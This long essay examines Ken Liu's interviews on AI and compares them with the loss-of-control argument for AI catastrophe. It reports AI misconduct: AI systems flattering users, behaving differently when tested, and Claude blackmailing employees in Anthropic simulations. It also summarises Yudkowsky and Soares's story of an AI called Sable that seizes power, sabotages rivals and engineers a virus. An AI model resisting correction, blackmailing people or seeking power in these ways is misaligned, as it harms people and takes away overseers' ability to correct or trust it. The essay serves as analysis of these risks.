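# Ken Liu on machine intelligence and stories of AI catastrophe

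## Who Ken Liu is, and the catastrophe arguments he is asked about

Ken Liu (born 1976) is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy, a translator of Chinese fiction, and a former programmer and corporate lawyer. Between 2024 and 2026 he gave a series of interviews about artificial intelligence. He said the main danger of AI is what people, companies and governments do with it, and he described science fiction as a kind of mythology with no special power to foresee the future. Other writers on AI worry more about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The best-known argument for that worry is that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Liu has said little about this argument directly, so any comparison has to start from what his interviewers asked him.

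### From programming to fiction

Liu was born in Lanzhou, in north-western China, and moved to the United States with his parents at the age of 11, according to the biography in The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI, modernity and what it means* (2025). He studied English at Harvard and took enough computer science classes to find work as a software engineer. He described his later career in Illinois Public Media's *Sci-fi author Ken Liu on his writing, AI, and sentient toasters*. He worked at Microsoft, then at a start-up with friends, then for some years as a corporate lawyer, and then as a litigation consultant, testifying as a computer science expert in technology lawsuits. He wrote and published fiction throughout, for about twenty years, and wrote short stories on his train commute because he had no time for novels. Around 2019 his writing earned enough to replace his day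 job.

Liu's story "The Paper Menagerie" was the first work of fiction to win all three of the Hugo, Nebula and World Fantasy awards. His longest work, the four-volume *Dandelion Dynasty*, follows a pre-modern society into modernity over more than a million words. Engineers fill the role that wizards have in most fantasy. AI is central to his recent fiction. *All That We See or Seem* (2025) is a thriller about Julia Z, a hacker who builds an AI assistant and runs it on her own hardware, while everyone around her subscribes to one that a company controls. *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know* (Liu, 2026), a short story that Literary Hub ran in September 2026, opens as an obituary for an AI that became known as a critic of other AIs.

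Many readers know Ken Liu first as a translator. He translated the first and third volumes of Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy into English, as the hosts note in ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, though press biographies, including The Star's, tend to credit him with all three. In 2015, the first volume became the first translated book to win the Hugo Award for best novel.

Liu sees the same activity in all of these careers. In NPR's *Author Ken Liu on AI, reality, and the world we're building*, he said that a program, a contract and a story are all structures built out of symbols under a system of rules. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts the podcast Manifold, that technology is any tangible manifestation of human mental patterns, and he counted law as a technology for ordering societies. His later remarks rely heavily on this definition. If a machine is a human habit of mind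 in tangible form, then a question about what AI will do quickly becomes a question about the people and institutions behind it. His career doesn't prove this starting assumption, but it does give him first-hand knowledge of how companies build technology and fight over it in court. He told Hsu that he once came close to becoming a computer science researcher, but he describes none of the jobs he held as research on machine learning or its safety.

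### What the interviewers asked

Most of the questions were about art. Brian Mackey recorded the earliest interview, the Illinois one, in 2024, before Liu gave a talk at the Champaign Public Library called "Crafting Time: Art in the Age of AI". The station broadcast the interview again in 2026, so remarks from it can look two years newer than they are. Mackey asked about Liu's path into writing, his novels and his translations, and then about the subject of the talk. Liu expected AI to affect art much as the printing press and the camera did, by taking over the copying and pushing people towards new forms. He rejected the forecasts that machines will make all the art while people just consume it, and that AI is a fad that will leave art unchanged.

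In Manifold's *Ken Liu* (13 February 2025), Liu was talking about AI that writes novels and makes movies when he told Hsu, "I certainly see no reason to be worried about it." The remark could easily be misread as his view of AI risk, which neither man brought up. Hsu had asked what he thought of the effort to create artificial intelligence and of its effect on art and storytelling, and Liu had just called machine-made imitations of existing art boring and a passing stage. Hsu's follow-up questions were also about art. He asked about a writing student who secretly hands in a language model's work, and about a Disney that uses AI to extend the *Star Wars* universe.

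In July 2025 Liu told DataCamp, a company that teaches data and AI skills online, that existential risk from AI was plausible, but he ranked it behind a nearer danger. Two podcasts followed in October, around the release of his novel. On NPR on October 12, Andrew Limbong asked about the book's plot, Liu's earlier careers, and the mood and tone he wanted for the book's world. Liu called that world neither a dystopia nor a utopia, and said that AI amplifies human tendencies in both directions. When Limbong asked whether this middle course reflected his own predictions, Liu replied that science fiction writers can almost never predict the future in a meaningful way. Two days later the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, released *Ken Liu on What AI Reveals About Humanity* (2025), part of a series in which it invites guests to describe positive futures. The show notes list collective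 dreaming, *Frankenstein*, Philip K. Dick and the difficulty of translation among the episode's topics. Liu's stops in November included Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. On November 10 The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted his South China Morning Post interview about AI, modernity and being American.

Liu's longest discussion of danger is in *Ken Liu on AI, Daoism, and Freedom* (2026), a ChinaTalk interview dated 7 May 2026. Jordan Schneider and Irene Zhang asked him about programming with AI, machine-made "slop", video games, prediction and Daoist philosophy. Zhang also asked about the scam call centres and trafficking rings of the Thai-Burmese border, which figure in the plot of his novel. Liu replied that the "real danger" of AI is that people will start treating other people as machines, and he contrasted this with the usual complaint that machines will replace people.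 They were not discussing extinction, so the passage can't serve as a verdict on it, even though the word "real" makes it sound like one.

Late in 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), a conversation between Liu and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer. The interviewer, Beatrice Erkers, who directs the Foresight Institute's programme on hopeful futures, asked why people's imaginations "keep sliding toward empire and catastrophe" and why Silicon Valley is so fond of comparing itself to the Renaissance. Palmer thought empires were easier to write about because a few characters hold all the power. Liu added that people exercising power like to present themselves as agents of an inevitable history, because it makes objections look pointless. He then turned from Silicon Valley to changes in working life that began a century or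 more ago.

Liu's view of what AI can do changed between 2025 and 2026, so the dates of his statements matter. In February 2025 he told Hsu that he was not interested in arguing over whether current systems are intelligent, and that large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language) would plateau. In May 2026 he told ChinaTalk that these models are clearly intelligent, though not conscious, and that it is silly to dismiss them as autocomplete.

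The transcripts also need some care. Illinois Public Media labels its transcript as machine-generated, and NPR warns that its own may contain errors and that the audio is the authoritative record. Manifold's transcript is the worst. It has Liu hoping that researchers will be less "period tentacle" about altered states of mind, where he presumably said "puritanical". It also has him saying "I don't think I'm a materialist", but the argument that follows only makes sense if he is one. He goes on to say that thought has a wholly material basis, and that he therefore sees no obstacle in principle to true artificial intelligence. The speaker labels are sometimes wrong too. Several of Liu's passages appear under Hsu's name, including one close to the centre of Liu's thinking, his complaint about a society in which people find purpose by acting "as cogs in a capitalist machine". A comment by Hsu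 about Liu's past interviews appears under Liu's name.

### Takeover stories and the loss-of-control argument

In their interviews, Mackey, Hsu, Limbong and the ChinaTalk hosts did not ask Liu whether people might lose control of advanced AI. His remarks on catastrophe are hard to interpret partly because the word is used for two different things.

One is the takeover story, a fictional or popular account in which a machine gains a will of its own and turns on humanity. Liu told ChinaTalk that older science fiction assumed an intelligent thing would also be conscious, with desires and intentions. Takeover stories rely heavily on that assumption, since their plots begin when the machine becomes conscious and finds that it wants something.

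The other is the loss-of-control argument, that AI more capable than people may pursue goals that people did not intend and cannot correct. The AI need not awaken or be malicious for this to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's earliest proponents, wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

Readers understandably confuse arguments about AI catastrophe with stories about it, since the same authors sometimes write both. Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. In a review of the book, *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, the literary scholar Lee Konstantinou points out that Yudkowsky also wrote a 660,000-word *Harry Potter* fan fiction. The middle of the 2025 book is a short story in which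 an AI called Sable awakens, quietly gathers money and power, sabotages rival AI companies, and with human help engineers a virus that causes cancer and leaves people more dependent on the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction, and that even the ending holds only if such a story is allowed to begin. So whether a reader finds Sable's plot far-fetched or gripping is not evidence for or against their argument.

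The first of the argument's four steps is the claim that AI systems will become better and faster than people at most work of economic or strategic importance. In Yudkowsky's earlier writing, this happens through recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Soares puts more weight on systems that start to work very well in domains far outside their training. Neither route depends on today's large language models, and neither man is especially worried about those.

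Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training does not reliably set a system's goals. They hold that a mind's capability is separate from its values, and that a company that rewards helpful behaviour gets a system that behaves helpfully under the conditions of training. They compare this with evolution. Human tastes led people to eat fairly well in the environment where those tastes evolved, but once people could invent their own food, the same tastes led them to products such as Splenda (Konstantinou's example). An AI able to invent what it prefers might likewise choose things that bear little resemblance to what its makers intended.

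Konstantinou finds the comparison unconvincing because the vast range of possible preferences tells us little about which ones a trained system is likely to have, and because human oddities such as sweeteners and birth control have traceable histories and are not random. This seems right, and it counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that the result will be bad. It counts less against the narrower claim that training is unreliable, for which there is direct evidence. Konstantinou himself lists systems that flatter users and feed their delusions, systems that behave differently when conditions resemble a test, and simulations contrived by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude disobeyed orders or tried to blackmail employees. This evidence does not show that the errors left after training will add up to goals incompatible with human survival.

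The third claim is that most goals give a system reasons to resist correction. The argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more power to act and less risk of interference from people or rival AIs. If somebody switches it off, it achieves nothing. Konstantinou objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat seeking power as if it meant maximizing it. He writes that his wish to cross the street does not compel him to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier. The example works well against the prediction that AI will seize everything, but a system only has to avoid being stopped for people to lose the ability to correct it.

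Finally, people would be unable to regain control. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the gap in ability from the first step. They admit they do not know how events would unfold, but they claim to know where almost all the paths lead, much as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. How alarming this is depends on how large the gap would be and whether people would notice the trouble while it was still small.

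Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from these steps that catastrophe is nearly certain. Konstantinou gives Yudkowsky's estimate of doom as 99.5 percent and Soares's as above 95 percent, and both men want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. If the conclusion needs all four steps, each must have a probability of about 98.7 percent, given the ones before it, for the conclusion to reach 95 percent. Someone who gives each step 80 percent ends up at about 41 percent. This calculation is a little unfair to them, because there may be other routes to the same disaster. Still, a person can find every step likely and be far from their conclusion, while estimating a risk that nobody would accept from a bridge or an aeroplane.

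Some of the people building AI also think it could lead to catastrophe, but they are less certain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the chance that civilization destroys itself through AI "non-zero and probably non-negligible". Both descriptions could cover misuse by people as well as loss of control, so they can't be compared directly with Yudkowsky's number. In May 2023 both men signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Konstantinou, who has no stake in the industry and dislikes much of Yudkowsky's philosophy, says he finds it hard to judge with confidence whether the book is right, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it.

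## Liu's main worry: institutions that treat people as machines

Liu's worry about AI follows from his definition of technology as human mental patterns in tangible form. In Borealism's *Myths from the Machine, with Ken Liu*, a newsletter interview from before his novel came out, he applied this definition to buildings, practices, institutions and ideas as well as machines. He said human technology expresses human nature as a beehive expresses bee nature. He told ChinaTalk that it is "nonsensical" to treat technology as external to people. In his view, someone who does long division on paper has already moved part of the thinking out of their head, and he doesn't think AI is significantly different. He compared a large language model to the literary critic Roland Barthes's picture of the modern writer, who recombines what millions of earlier authors have written.

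The beehive comparison doesn't address whose mind a technology expresses. A call-centre script expresses what managers want, and the workers who read it aloud usually had no part in writing it. Liu comes closer to addressing this in an interview with Lee (2025) for a creative writing programme in Singapore. He borrowed the economist W. Brian Arthur's idea that technology is a kind of language and inventions express their makers' values.

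Under the definition, an AI system can also come entirely from human minds and still behave in ways its makers didn't choose or want. Liu told Manifold that an ordinary program embodies the programmer's ideas exactly, but that nobody fully understands why today's neural networks work so well.

### No fixed path

If technology is something people express, it has no course of its own, and Liu denies that any technological path is inevitable. One of his examples is the car. In 1900, electric, steam and petrol cars were competing, and American factories built more steam and electric cars than petrol ones. His *Dandelion Dynasty* novels explore the same idea through a society that reaches modernity by way of silk, bamboo and East Asian philosophy. He told Illinois Public Media that much of the push for AI comes from capitalist efforts to save money, but that other futures are possible. He said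 the printing press could also have developed very differently.

The car shows how a choice between technologies can start open and become hard to reverse. Petrol had physical advantages over the batteries of the time, and once countries had built filling stations and garages around it, switching became very expensive. People probably have the most influence over a technology early on, when they know least about it.

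Liu doesn't always talk as if the future were open. He told ChinaTalk that reducing people to parts of a machine is "the relentless pattern of modernity" and that people will "inevitably" find new ways to do it. This is consistent with an open future if he means that the pressure to mechanize people is constant under capitalism, but the form a technology takes can vary. On that reading, his worry is about institutions, and AI is the latest tool they use to mechanize people.

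### From the assembly line to the call centre

Liu's account of how this happens starts with the assembly line. A firm breaks a job into standard steps so that the output is predictable and one worker can easily stand in for another. The workers then have less to decide, and they repeat the same motions with as little variation as possible. Once the job consists of following instructions, a machine that can follow instructions can take it over. The harm that concerns Liu most happens to the workers before a machine replaces them.

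His main example is call centres, where managers tell staff to follow the script and not to exercise their own empathy. Liu says such workers have to think of themselves as "essentially language models", and that this is why AI replaces them so easily.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, partly supports Liu's view. It followed 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, and it seems to have spread the best agents' habits to the others. This is close to Liu's complaint that firms appropriate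 workers' creativity and standardize their initiative.

Other results in the same study count against him. Agents who had used the assistant still worked faster during its outages, which suggests they had learned from it. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often. Standardized advice can evidently teach people and make an unpleasant job more bearable, at least as long as the company still employs people to do it.

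Liu makes a similar argument about emotional support, which has become a service that people pay for. Employers were selling warmth long before AI. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how an airline trained flight attendants to produce it on demand, which she called emotional labour. Once a company decides what warmth should sound like and sells it, an AI companion can compete with the person who used to supply it. It is less certain that AI can compete here than in a call centre, because some people pay a therapist or a carer precisely so that another human will listen. Liu expects human work to command a premium as machine-made work spreads.

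He thinks this premium could lead to abuse. He told ChinaTalk that most commentary on deepfakes and bots focuses on better ways to tell real accounts from fake ones. If that succeeds, anyone who wants to manipulate opinion will need real people, and some will get them by force. In his novel, a crime boss called the Prince uses migrants as slave labour at data farms and argues that every great civilization has relied on slavery. When the Boston newspaper Sampan asked him about this in *Ken Liu ‘Prediction Is a Fool’s Game’*, Liu answered that "modernity launders suffering", meaning that it keeps the suffering out of sight so that the people who benefit can disclaim responsibility.

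Liu said he was sure that somebody was already enslaving people to make online content, but he gave no example. Forced online labour does exist. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. These scam operations show that criminals will use captives for repetitive work at a keyboard, but not that better bot detection would lead to more such operations.

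### Data, surveillance and hidden reliance on AI

Liu is harsher about AI companies. He told ChinaTalk that the only reason they offer AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, is to obtain emails, calendars and other data they would otherwise never see. He said the user becomes the company's agent. "Only" is too strong, since companies also charge for agents and people find them useful. But an agent has to read a calendar to manage it, so a company that wants to help will ask for the same permissions as one that wants the data, and the user can't tell from the request which the company wants.

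Liu describes surveillance in general as something people bought for themselves. Unlike the state system in Orwell's *1984*, it grew out of decades of consumer decisions in which people gave up a little privacy for some convenience. Companies now hold the data and willingly share it with governments, and he thinks most people don't mind. This seems right about phones and smart speakers, but it is less fair to people whose employer or school chose the software. Even willing customers chose their devices one at a time and never agreed to the whole system.

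Liu also criticizes leaders who rely on AI without saying so. Discussing art on Manifold, he called the label "uses some AI" meaningless. He wanted authors to explain which sentences a model had adjusted and which passages it had drafted, so that readers could judge how much of the work came from a human mind. The case for disclosure is stronger when a judge or a minister uses AI, because people can't ignore an official decision the way they can put down a book.

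This has already happened in American courts. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew court orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. The judges did not acknowledge until October, after a senator asked for an explanation, that members of their staff had used AI to draft the orders.

Lawyers and litigants make such errors far more often. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which somebody submitted material invented by AI, typically citations to cases that don't exist. It had about 490 entries by October 2025. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because it includes only the cases in which a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without any trouble. Many of the people in it had no lawyer, and some of them may have had no help at all without a chatbot.

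*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, reports more favourable results. The researchers gave 127 law students six legal tasks to complete using a specialist legal tool, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, or no AI. Both tools made the students much faster and improved the quality of most of the work. The general model added some invented material, but students using the specialist tool, which looks up real legal sources, produced about as much invented material as students without AI. The trial tested 2024 systems, so the exact figures are old, but it suggests that false citations result more from particular tools and careless checking than from AI assistance in general.

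Scientists rarely disclose their use of AI, even when journals ask them to. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in the frequency of words such as "delves" across more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that 70 percent of 5,114 journals had adopted a policy on AI, usually one requiring disclosure, but AI-assisted writing grew just as quickly in those journals as in the others. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed any use of AI.

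Not all the other authors were hiding something, since many used no AI and many others only had it correct their English, which Liu would probably treat like spell-checking. Word counts can't distinguish a polished sentence from an invented argument, but they do show that a disclosure rule without enforcement achieves very little. Liu proposes that authors disclose far more detail than the journals ask for.

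### Talos, and what happens to people's own judgment

Talos, Julia Z's home-built assistant in Liu's novel, is Liu's alternative to company-owned assistants. He calls it an "egolet", a small copy of its owner's self. He thinks of a neural network as a camera for decisions. A model trained on a writer's published books captures only what the writer chose to say, and Liu told ChinaTalk that for everything he says, there are ten things he has decided not to say. People have trained models on his interviews, and he thought the results were garbage and sounded nothing like him. A faithful copy would also need rejected drafts and private hesitations, and he doubts anyone would hand those to Google or OpenAI. So an egolet is possible only if its owner controls the training, the data and the hardware.

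In *All That We See or Seem*, Liu (2025) shows how this might work when Julia repairs a school's AI model infected by a computer worm. An AI called Talos extends what she can notice, but she does the investigating herself. She copies the model onto graphics cards from used gaming PCs and puts on an outdated pair of glasses that need no cloud subscription. Then she walks around inside a visualization of the model while questioning it. Talos compares the model's behaviour with what is normal for its type and alerts her to an anomaly. Julia recognizes the worm's damage, she and Talos find the rest, and she writes the recommendations for the school herself.

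Talos solves the problem of whom an assistant works for, but its owner can still become dependent on it. In a passage that Liu read aloud on ChinaTalk, Julia has to write code without Talos, which she has little experience of doing, and finds it the hardest part of the job. She has lost some of the skill even though she owns her tools outright. Few people could build a Talos, and its complete record of everything its owner decided not to say would be disastrous if stolen.

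Several studies have found the same loss of skill in real users. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, and it averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Experienced people may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI before and after the clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The clinics didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may explain part of the drop.

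How people use the AI matters a great deal, though. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. An ordinary chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48 percent, but on a later exam without it, its users scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help raised practice marks by 127 percent, and its users did about as well on the exam as students without AI.

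These results are consistent with Liu's remark to NPR that AI amplifies human tendencies in both directions, and they make his worry about institutions more specific. A chatbot that gives answers is quicker and easier to deploy, and its drawbacks show up later, in an exam or an outage. An employer that measures output per hour has little reason to choose the version that teaches.

### Individual choice or a different society

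Liu's main worry is about institutions, but he didn't call for changing them when Zhang asked on ChinaTalk how Daoism would regard surveillance and data collection. He said he saw no "magical solution" except for individuals to make the right choices, and he thought society might have to go through years of folly first.

This remedy is weak given Liu's own account of how surveillance arose. If it grew out of millions of small decisions that each seemed sensible, a person who opts out now loses the convenience and leaves the system almost unchanged. Call-centre workers have even less freedom to opt out, since they may lose their jobs if they abandon the script. But Zhang had asked about a philosophy of personal freedom, and Liu's answer was mostly about how people direct their attention, where individual choice does have some effect.

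His answer on Manifold fits the diagnosis much better. Hsu had asked about machine-made *Star Wars* stories, and Liu raised the question of jobs himself. He said that many people in the arts make a living by producing clichés, and that machines will do that better. He called it a "terrible answer" to keep the machines out so that people can go on acting like machines, and said society should find a way to give people the income they need. He also considered the objection that work provides purpose as well as money. He replied that if people can find purpose only in repetitive tasks, society has failed them and must work harder to help them find something better. He said a species that has walked on the moon ought to be able to keep everyone fed and healthy and give them a sense of purpose.

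Liu doesn't say who would pay for this or where the purpose would come from, though the income would be easier to provide. In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. The larger payment led people to work a little over an hour less per week, and they spent most of that time on leisure. On average, they did not move into better jobs. More leisure is a good use of the money, but the result suggests that income alone won't supply the meaning Liu wants people to have. Income also doesn't replace the bargaining power workers have when employers need them. That loss matters greatly to people who worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions come to need them less.

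Liu was more cautious about policy when he spoke to Lee in November 2025. He said that the technology was ahead of scientific understanding, and that policy proposals made too early might "prematurely optimize for the wrong thing". This needn't conflict with what he said on Manifold, since a government can support people who lose their jobs without knowing what AI will be able to do next. His caution is harder to reconcile with his views on data and on the openness of technological paths, because companies are already collecting the emails and calendars, and if AI develops as the car did, the choices will be much harder to change by the time scientists understand the technology.

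## Science fiction as myth, not forecast

Liu thinks novels and films are bad places to look for forecasts of AI catastrophe. He told ChinaTalk that science fiction has "a very bad track record of predicting anything" and that its few successes are mostly luck. Writers can't help extrapolating from present trends, but the future depends on accidents, such as which of a thousand teams working on a problem happens to solve it. He suspects that writers claim foresight partly because they feel they need an excuse for getting paid to have fun.

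Liu has held this view for years. In TORCH's *National myth*, an earlier podcast from Oxford, he called extrapolation "probably the worst way to do future prediction". He compared science fiction to a photo filter that brings out hard-to-see features of the present. For example, he reads Philip K. Dick's androids as a metaphor for the feeling that the people around us aren't quite real.

In Liu's view, the image is the part of a science fiction story that lasts. Writers bring it back from the collective unconscious, Carl Jung's term for a shared store of images and myths, and later generations use it to think. A reader who doubts Jung can still accept most of this, because some images clearly stay useful long after the technology in their stories has dated.

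### Two novels and three laws

Liu's main example is *1984*, which he thinks was wrong about who would build a surveillance society. Yet people still use "Big Brother" when they talk about being watched, and Liu believes the phrase has shaped how they think about privacy.

This is a little hard on Orwell, who said in 1949 that something like the society he described could arrive, not that it necessarily would. A warning shouldn't be judged as a forecast, since people who heed it may prevent what it describes. Liu also doesn't mention that the novel can mislead people about where to look for danger. Someone who learned from *1984* what surveillance looks like will watch the government but may never think about their phone. Similarly, someone who expects dangerous AI to look like the Terminator may not worry about a polite and useful system that is becoming hard to switch off.

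Liu's other example is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He told The Star that the creature has become a figure "akin to a god", through which people work out their anxieties about technology. He told ChinaTalk that the creature's education in language, morality and desire is "eerily like the way LLMs are trained". He also thought the questions people ask about the creature resemble those Anthropic asks about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or what is good for them.

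The comparison to Frankenstein's creature is better than Liu had time to show. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family through a crack in a wall, and he educates himself from a few books he finds in the woods, with nobody choosing his lessons. He reads *Paradise Lost* as true history and compares himself first to Adam and then, more often, to Satan. The comparison fails on motive, because the creature kills out of loneliness and rejection, and Liu doesn't think language models are conscious.

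Readers often conclude that Frankenstein, the maker, is to blame, which fits Liu's view of technology. But the novel also contains an argument about extinction, because Frankenstein agrees to build the creature a mate, then tears her apart for fear that the couple's descendants could threaten the human species. By then he has lost control of the creature, who tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" Readers can therefore learn from the myth either to look after what they make or not to make what they can't stop. The myth helps people ask questions about both care and control, but they need some other way to answer them.

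Liu told The Star that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics were always more interesting as literary devices than as engineering. The laws require a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself, with the earlier laws taking priority. Liu called them "impossibly vague" and said they need value judgments that can't easily be turned into code. He is right, and Asimov based many plots on robots that follow the laws with strange results. But vagueness is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because Anthropic now writes its principles for Claude in ordinary prose and trains the model to interpret them. Knowing whether the training has worked is harder.

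### Why the stories turn to empire and catastrophe

In Singapore, Lee told Liu that the default story about advanced AI in Western media is one of existential threat, citing the malicious AI in *Mission: Impossible*, and asked whether such stories crowd out vital conversations. Liu replied that there isn't, and probably shouldn't be, "a single narrative about advanced AI". He listed some of the debates, over training data, the environment, human work and creativity, and whether these systems deserve the word "intelligence". He didn't mention loss of control, but he ended the list with "and so on", so we can't conclude much from the omission.

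His best-known line from the interview came later, in an answer about artists. He said that many stories about AI are purely dystopian, and that he prefers to dream of a world where AI is "just another technology" that can make people both more and less human. He was describing the premise of *All That We See or Seem*, and his preference for imagining such a world is not evidence that it is coming. He then added that AI might one day develop consciousness and a craft of its own, but that this was "for another story".

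In the Asterisk conversation between Liu and colleagues, Palmer said that people who feel they are in a crisis look to other periods, as the French did when they dressed like Romans after the Revolution. People in technology look to periods they associate with disruptive inventions. She also suggested that empires are easier to write fiction about than the European Union. Liu cited Venice as an example of history used to serve power, which stole the body of St Mark from Alexandria to prove itself a great Christian city. Palmer replied that telling history as the work of great forces takes away nearly everyone's agency, just as telling it as the work of great men does.

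Palmer's point fits stories about empire better than stories about catastrophe, but it also applies to AI. A robot uprising has a villain, a date and a handful of heroes, while a slow loss of human influence across thousands of offices would be as hard to dramatize as the European Union. If so, popular fiction will contain far more sudden takeovers than gradual ones, whichever is more likely.

### Who does the harm in Liu's own stories

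Liu's short story "The Perfect Match" (2012) is close to the views he gives in interviews. A company named Centillion runs an AI assistant, Tilly, which picks a man's music and his dates. His neighbour persuades him that Tilly is narrowing his life, and they try to sabotage it. Centillion's founder catches them and offers them jobs. Tilly has no ambitions of its own, and the harm comes from a company with a business model and from customers who like the service. The story was also a fairly good forecast, which counts against Liu's claim that science fiction has always got the future wrong.

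The three "Gods" stories (2014–15), a source for the television series *Pantheon*, are much darker. A company secretly scans the brain of a dying engineer and puts the copy to work as software. He and other uploaded minds break free, and the fighting that follows devastates much of the world. The company commits the first wrong by enslaving a mind, but after that, minds more capable than any living person pursue their own aims and nobody can regain control of them. This is closer to the loss-of-control argument than anything Liu says about AI in his interviews, but these minds used to be people and their anger is human, so the plot doesn't depend on AI training going wrong.

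Liu would object to anyone using his fiction as evidence of his beliefs. He told ChinaTalk that he deliberately writes with "very little messaging" and counts it a success when readers find opposite views in the same work. He told Lee that he doesn't write social commentary. In the "Gods" stories, he imagines machine minds doing terrible damage that begins with a wrong committed by humans, but the stories can't show that he expects such a war.

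The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also traces the danger to companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a thought experiment in which a robot ordered to make paper clips kills everyone because people are in the way. Chiang replied that the modern corporation is what pursues a goal without remorse in our society, as the historian Jill Lepore retold it in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026). He sees no particular reason to expect robots to behave like that unless the people who run corporations build them to.

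It's a good joke with a serious point, but the loss-of-control argument does include a reason, which is that power helps with almost any goal. Corporations arguably support the argument, because governments struggle to restrain them even though they consist of people who can resign, leak documents or vote. A more capable system without those people would presumably be harder to restrain.

In Charlie Jane Anders's *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), Chiang said it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour and very hard to see how it could help labour against capital. He is gloomier than Liu, who hopes for an art form as new as cinema once was. The two men largely agree about readers. Chiang told Anders that no writer can be clear enough for Elon Musk to understand a story as intended. Liu told ChinaTalk that Tolkien isn't to blame for Palantir, the data company that took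 its name from his seeing stones. Chiang also advised writers to set sentient machines in the distant future, or explain how they work, so that nobody mistakes them for chatbots.

### How far the argument reaches

Lepore disagrees with Liu about prediction. She told Scientific American that she finds some science fiction "terrifyingly prescient", and her favourite example is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine supplies everything to people living in cells until it breaks down and they die. Liu could reply that Forster was lucky and that we have forgotten hundreds of stories whose predictions were wrong. That is probably true, though neither Liu nor Lepore has counted them. Liu's wider claim about extrapolation is too strong, since the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, roughly as Gordon Moore had predicted.

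If Liu is right that science fiction tells us nothing about the future, hopeful stories are no more reliable as forecasts than dark ones. Liu accepted this in the TORCH podcast, where he discussed the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will outgrow ours and transform everything. He said it has seemed about thirty years away since the 1960s, and called it displaced religious fervour and a way for people to avoid solving their own problems. A novel in which AI is just another technology is likewise no more credible as a prediction than *The Terminator*. The repeated delays show that forecasters got the timing of the Singularity wrong, but they don't show that it will never happen.

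None of this affects the loss-of-control argument, whose steps a person could examine without ever having seen a film.

### What models learn from stories about AI

Liu describes myths as affecting people. But language models learn from stories too, so a false story about AI could conceivably become a little truer because a model trained on it. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

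In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) re-examined the simulations in which Claude tried to blackmail employees. They concluded that its safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI to behave. They think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. In partial support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

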